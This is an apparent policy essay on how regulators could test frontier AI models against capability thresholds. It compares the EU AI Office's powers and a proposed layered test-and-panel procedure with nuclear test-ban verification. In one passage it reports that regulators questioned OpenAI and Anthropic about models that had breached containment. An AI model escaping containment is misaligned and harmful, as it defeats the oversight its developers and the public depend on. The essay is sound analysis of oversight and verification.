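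The European Commission now has the strongest testing powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's documents are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*). The office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

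The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 members. European Commission rules require them to be independent of AI providers. Members have already contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The requests covered every such breach, any effect on the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

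These requests are the usual first step. The AI Office sent its first formal ones on 29 August, including a set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A provider that ignores a request or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

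The Commission's weak points are staff and method. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and has to keep up with dozens of models above the EU's compute threshold. The AI Act requires "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" for judging high-impact capabilities but does not name any. A provider that lost could therefore dispute whether the test was appropriate, much as Moscow disputed the American formula.

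A court could make the finding instead. Anthropic proposed something close to this in a draft bill that Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the US government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Judges are independent of both sides and have to give reasons. But the bill puts the whole burden of proof on the government, so in the example above a score of 59 would not be enough. Even a score of 100 might not be enough, because it shows an ability and the government would still have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. Without licensing, each side could bring its own evaluator with its own method, and the judge would have to choose between them.

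The nearest international equivalent is a technical body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that such a body coordinate verification, while the United States and China could also check compliance independently. Independent checks would reassure governments that do not trust the body, but different methods could lead to different verdicts. To prepare for this, the two countries could follow the example of the 1988 experiment. Before the agreement took effect, each could test one American and one Chinese model with its own method, and they could then work out why their scores differed.

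### Access, secrecy and appeal

The best test often exposes the most confidential information. American scientists knew that debris analysis was more accurate than seismology, but they did not use it routinely on Soviet nuclear tests because it required access to the site and might have revealed secrets of weapon design. AI evaluators face a similar choice. They can learn a good deal by sending a model questions over the internet, but they may need to retrain it to find out what an attacker could do with a stolen copy, and retraining usually requires access to the weights.

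The European Commission could require access to source code, weights and the computers that host the model under its draft rules on evaluations, according to the law firm CMS. No American company would want to hand its weights to a Chinese inspector, and no Chinese company would want to hand its weights to an American one. Inspectors could instead bring their tasks to a sealed computer at the developer's site and take away only the scores. The developer would then have to trust that the tasks were fair, and the inspectors would have to trust that the computer was running the right model.

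A developer accused of crossing a threshold will want to see the hidden tasks its model was tested on, but once it has seen them, the regulator can't use them again. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the final rules, which have applied since 10 August 2026. They let a provider see the file and submit written observations on the Commission's preliminary findings, and they also protect confidential information. The regulator could reconcile these rights with secret tests by showing the tasks to the provider's outside experts under a duty of confidentiality and publishing them after the case is over. It would then need a steady supply of new tasks, which would be expensive.

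Too much secrecy damages trust in the result. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of five past nuclear tests. Publishing them would have let outside seismologists check the disputed correction, but the US government refused, even though, according to van der Vink and Paine, Moscow had given permission. A regulator should at least publish its scoring rule, its elicitation budget and the results for a few older models, so that outsiders can see whether the method gives sensible answers.

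EU providers can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Appeals over a model have to be fast, because the model will be obsolete if a judgment takes a year. The law also has to determine whether the developer can release the model during the appeal. Allowing release would give developers a reason to appeal every time, while blocking it could let a faulty test keep a model off the market for most of its commercial life. A short deadline, perhaps 30 days, for a second test by a different team would reduce both problems.

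Rules for changing the threshold should be separate from rules for changing the measurement method. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was a political choice. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75, President Nixon proposed 100, and the defense secretary insisted on at least 150, although seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits. Legislators are entitled to make such choices about AI, but when they or their officials can also change the method after seeing a result, nobody can tell whether a finding changed because of evidence or politics. A technical body could revise the method on a published schedule and recalculate past results each time, while the legislature kept control of the threshold.

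### A layered design

Most of these proposals fit into one procedure, in which training compute selects the models to examine, capability tests decide the clear cases, and experts decide the rest. For example:

1. A developer that plans a training run above a stated compute threshold notifies the regulator.
2. The regulator, or an evaluator it assigns, gives the model 400 hidden tasks under the protocol. If the model solves 220 or more, it is over the 50% line. If it solves 180 or fewer, it is under.
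3. For scores from 181 to 219, a panel of experts decides within 30 days. It can order more tests, and the developer can't release the model until the panel has decided.

A smaller test would send more models to the panel. A model with a true success rate of 44% would go to the panel about a third of the time in this design, and about three-quarters of the time with only 100 tasks.

Vanschoren proposes a similar order, with capability tests first and more expensive safety tests only for models that pass a certain level or that developers intend for high-risk uses. The safety tests look at what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. This order makes good use of a small staff, but it is hard to reconcile with Vanschoren's warning that a model below the frontier can still help with a cyberattack or a weapon. A weak general model that was good at hacking would not be given the tests that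 would reveal this unless its developer said it was intended for a high-risk use.

A compute threshold also misses small models that have learned from large ones, so the procedure needs other ways to identify models for review. The EU has several, including alerts from the scientific panel, a complaints channel for companies that build on a model, and a tool for whistleblowers. These work only after someone has noticed a problem, so a regulator should also test a random sample of models below the threshold. This would show how often the threshold misses models it should catch, which nobody can learn by testing only the models above it.

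Critics could also object that an expert panel brings back the vagueness that the tests were supposed to remove. Two panels might well decide the same case differently. The design limits this by giving the panel only the close cases and one narrow question, whether the model can solve half the tasks of a stated kind. That is much easier to answer than whether the model is superintelligent, and the panel can order more tests. But the law would have to stop the panel from weighing a model's benefits against its risks, which the June 2026 discussion draft would require auditors to do.

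Delay is a more serious objection. Four weeks of testing and 30 days of review are a long time when leading models replace each other every few months, and meanwhile the company may be using the model to help build the next one. The rule could restrict internal use as well as release while a case is open. Companies would resist this restriction, and it would be justified only if the threshold marked something dangerous.

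The panel's verdict would not be enough to convict someone under a ban backed by prison. A prosecutor might rely on a score of 220 or more and proof that the defendant knew about it. A score of 200 and a split vote among the experts would give a jury an obvious reason to doubt, even if the regulator had been right to keep the model off the market.
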